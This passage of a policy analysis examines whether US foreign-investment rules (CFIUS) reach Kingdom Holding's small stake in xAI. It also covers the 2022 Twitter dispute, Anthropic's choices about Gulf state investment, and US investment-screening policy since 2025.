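The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. Before 2020, it could review only deals that might give a foreign investor control of an American business. New regulations then added some non-controlling investments, as the Treasury explained in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (Federal Register, 2020).

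A non-controlling stake is reviewable only if the American company works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain at least one of three rights, according to the text of the regulation on the legal site FindLaw:

- access to important technical information that the company has not published
- a board seat, an observer's place on the board or the right to nominate a director
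- a part in major decisions beyond voting its shares

These rules set no minimum percentage. In an official example, a foreign company buys 4% of a manufacturer of critical technology and gets the right to send an observer to board meetings, which makes the stake reviewable. In another, an investor in a fund has none of the three rights, and the rules do not cover its indirect stake.

Kingdom Holding's 1.7% stake was therefore not too small to review. Whether it could be reviewed depends on the company's contract with xAI, which is not public, and on whether xAI's business fell into one of the three categories in May 2024. Receiving ordinary financial reports as a shareholder would not make the stake reviewable, because the regulations do not treat information about financial performance as technical information.

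### Did Kingdom Holding have to notify CFIUS?

Most investors can choose whether to notify CFIUS of a deal. Clearance protects them from most later reviews, but if they don't notify, CFIUS may review the deal after it has closed. In 2020 President Trump ordered a Chinese company to sell StayNTouch, an American software firm it had bought more than a year earlier, according to Brookings' *The national security grounds for investigating Musk's Twitter acquisition*.

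Some state-backed investors must notify the US government of their investments. Under *Substantial interest* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the requirement applies only if the investor is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in the American company and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. Both thresholds were still in force in August 2026, and the government had last amended that part of the rules in September 2020.

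Kingdom Holding was well below both thresholds. It bought about 1.7% of xAI, and PIF owned 16.87% of Kingdom Holding. Even if Kingdom Holding had bought the whole Series B, its stake would only just have reached 25%, and PIF's holding in the firm would still have been about a third of the required 49%. HUMAIN, which PIF owns, would meet the 49% threshold but not the 25% one, because its stake was only about 1.2% of xAI at the merger valuation.

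A separate rule, in eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, applies when a foreign investor gains control, or one of the three rights, in an American company with critical technologies that it would need a US license to export to that investor. This rule has no 25% threshold for the investor's stake, and it too exempts purely passive shareholders.

It is not publicly known whether xAI had such technologies in May 2024. US export rules did not then specifically restrict model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, but xAI could have had other technology that needed a license. The Biden administration introduced a restriction on model weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would scrap the restriction.

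No CFIUS review of Kingdom Holding's xAI stake is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none took place, because the committee normally neither confirms nor denies its cases.

### The dispute over Twitter in 2022

Kingdom Holding's earlier investment with Musk prompted a public demand for a review. On 31 October 2022, four days after Musk bought Twitter, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen about the Saudi stake in the company, according to *A Senator Thinks Elon Musk's Foreign Entanglements Are a Problem*, from Murphy's office. The New Arab reported that he publicly argued the Saudis had "a clear interest in repressing political speech". Kingdom Holding described the deal as part of its long-term investment strategy.

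One difficulty for Murphy was the age of the Saudi stake. Kingdom Holding paid $300 million for more than 3% of Twitter in 2011, when CFIUS had no power over non-controlling stakes, as Axios' *Elon Musk and Twitter's Saudi situation* (2022) pointed out. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Senator wants Twitter probe by CFIUS* (2022) raised the question of whether the committee had jurisdiction.

CFIUS might have had jurisdiction if the Twitter takeover gave existing shareholders new rights. The Washington Post reported that Musk's terms gave investors of $250 million or more access to confidential company information. Kingdom Holding's Twitter shares were worth about $263 million at the takeover price, just above that level, and the prince's were worth far more. But the CFIUS rule requires that an investor receive technical information, and the report did not establish that either of them did.

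Brookings went further than Murphy and argued that President Biden had strong grounds to block the takeover or make the foreign investors sell. Its article cited the personal data Twitter held, the platform's role in elections and a 2018 campaign in which thousands of automated accounts praised the Saudi crown prince. It also listed Chinese investors who had abandoned bids for minority stakes in American technology companies during CFIUS reviews, including one for 15% of Western Digital. Those cases are weak evidence of how the committee would treat a Saudi investor.

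The thresholds do not support the article's further suggestion that the Saudi and Qatari investors' government ties had probably made notification compulsory. Qatar's state fund would meet the 49% threshold but not the one for stake size, because the $375 million it committed was less than 1% of the $44 billion purchase price. Kingdom Holding would meet neither threshold.

The concern about user data had a recent basis. In August 2022 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had accepted a luxury watch and cash for information about critics of the Saudi government. The case is good evidence that Saudi officials wanted Twitter's data, but they sought it by bribing an employee, which does not require owning shares.

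Biden said Musk's relationships with other countries were "worthy of being looked at". Yellen said she saw no basis for an investigation, but two weeks later she said she had misspoken and that a CFIUS review could be appropriate. The government never announced a review, and Kingdom Holding kept its shares.

### Anthropic's decisions on Gulf money

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, turned down Saudi money in the same spring that xAI accepted it. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors for national security reasons. The shares for sale belonged to FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange that had invested early in Anthropic.

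The refusal did not cover the whole Gulf. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was the largest buyer of FTX's shares in Anthropic, agreeing to pay about $500 million. That money went to FTX's estate, so Anthropic gained a shareholder owned by a Gulf state but received no money from the sale.

In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED published parts of the leaked message in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. Amodei acknowledged that the decision would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside". But he thought that refusing to let any bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

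He mainly argued that the Gulf had so much capital that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its rivals without it. He wanted the investment to be purely financial, and he still opposed building large AI data centers in the region because he thought they could give authoritarian governments direct control of powerful technology.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In the memo, Amodei said it is consistent to want a rule against something and still do it reluctantly once the rule has failed and everyone else is doing it. This is a reasonable defense against the charge of hypocrisy, but any competing company could use it, so it doesn't show where Anthropic would stop.

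The company soon accepted Gulf state money. It named the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, among the investors in its $13 billion round of September 2025. In February 2026 MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investor, co-led the company's $30 billion round. Neither announcement named a Saudi investor.

Anthropic's rivals had already taken such money. MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Oman Investment Authority joined xAI's Series C in December 2024, alongside Kingdom Holding. MGX had invested in OpenAI that October, and in January 2025 it became one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center project. Governments own or back these funds, so they are much clearer examples of Gulf state money than Kingdom Holding.

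### Which objections apply to a stake of this size?

Amodei himself warned in the memo that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf backers soft power over a company, making their later requests harder to refuse. He proposed taking only money that came without such conditions and holding firm if investors asked for more.

Kingdom Holding had little leverage of this kind in May 2024. It supplied only a small part of the Series B, and Musk had other backers with first refusal, so xAI could probably have found the money elsewhere. That also makes xAI's need for capital a weak argument for accepting Kingdom Holding's investment. Kingdom Holding now depends on Musk far more than he depends on it, because SpaceX shares are a large part of its assets and it owns only a tiny part of SpaceX. The objection is stronger against Gulf investors as a group, since a company that keeps raising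 billions has reason to keep its repeat backers happy.

Whether technology leaks to an investor depends less on the size of the stake than on the information the investor receives. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, an Indiana University professor who has reviewed foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica in June 2026 that the key question about SpaceX's China-based investors was whether they had received nonpublic information. A lawyer for Tomales Bay Capital, which sold access to SpaceX shares through its funds, replied that its investors were passive and had seen only fund accounts and valuations.

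Court records from the same dispute are a reason to be cautious about such assurances. In 2021 the head of Tomales Bay offered a potential Chinese investor visits to SpaceX and interviews with its chief financial officer, according to meeting minutes. The records also show that funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, which had money from the Qatari royal family, invested about $48 million between 2017 and 2020, though it is unclear whose money they used.

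Kingdom Holding is not known to have received any technical information from xAI. But a shareholder with a small stake and a long relationship with Musk could learn things informally, and limits on its formal rights would not prevent that.

One objection is that Gulf investors also do business in China and could pass on what they learn. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to examine G42, an Emirati AI company, over its Chinese ties. G42, which later helped found MGX, said it was cutting those ties. But G42 wanted advanced American chips, which are a much more direct route to technology than a minority shareholding.

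Kingdom Holding has itself invested in countries that Washington treats as adversaries. In 2013 it bought into the Chinese online retailer now called JD.com. In August 2022 it disclosed that it had put about $500 million into three Russian energy companies earlier that year, around the time of the invasion of Ukraine. These purchases are evidence that the firm did not avoid such countries, but not that it shared anything with them.

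The remaining objection is that accepting the money rewards authoritarian governments and makes them more respectable. This still partly applies to a small stake, since PIF's indirect interest in Kingdom Holding's SpaceX shares was worth about $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026. But the Saudi government gains less prestige from an investment by a private prince, particularly one it had detained, than from an investment by its own fund.

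Supporters of Gulf investment also argue that it ties the region to American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warned in 2025 that shutting Gulf countries out would push them toward China. This is mainly an argument for selling them chips and building data centers there. It applies to HUMAIN's partnership with xAI, but Kingdom Holding's purchase of shares did not commit Saudi Arabia to using any American product.

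### US policy since 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered a faster review process for investors from allied and partner countries, including sovereign wealth funds, provided they avoided partnerships with US adversaries, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Treasury then began work on the Known Investor Program, in which CFIUS would collect information about frequent investors before they proposed a deal.

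Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) reported that the proposed criteria focused on an investor's history with CFIUS and ties to adversary countries, and did not formally limit the program to particular countries. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program* reported that applicants would have to disclose their business partners and commercial exposure in adversary countries. Kingdom Holding could therefore apply, but its Russian investments would probably attract questions.

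The program was still a pilot in September 2026. Chris Pilkerton, a senior Treasury official, expected it to start early in 2027, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). He said it would make reviews more efficient without formally changing their timetable. The names of the investors in the pilot are confidential.

In Congress, questions about SpaceX's foreign shareholders have focused on China. On 5 February 2026, days after SpaceX announced its takeover of xAI, Democratic senators Warren and Kim (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in *Letter to the Department of Defense on Chinese Investment in SpaceX*. They asked how many shares belonged to investors with ties to China or other adversaries, whether those investors had access to nonpublic information, and whether the Pentagon had consulted CFIUS. They wrote that the takeover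 made these questions more pressing, but did not mention Kingdom Holding or any other Gulf investor.

SpaceX has drawn a similar distinction. ProPublica wrote that the company, citing regulatory risks, barred mainland Chinese and Hong Kong investors from its June share offering. PIF, however, had been in talks to buy into the same offering. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026) reported that other American AI companies were also excluding Chinese buyers.

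Novelly (2026), in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress*, reported in November that lawmakers might examine how the US military had become so reliant on SpaceX.
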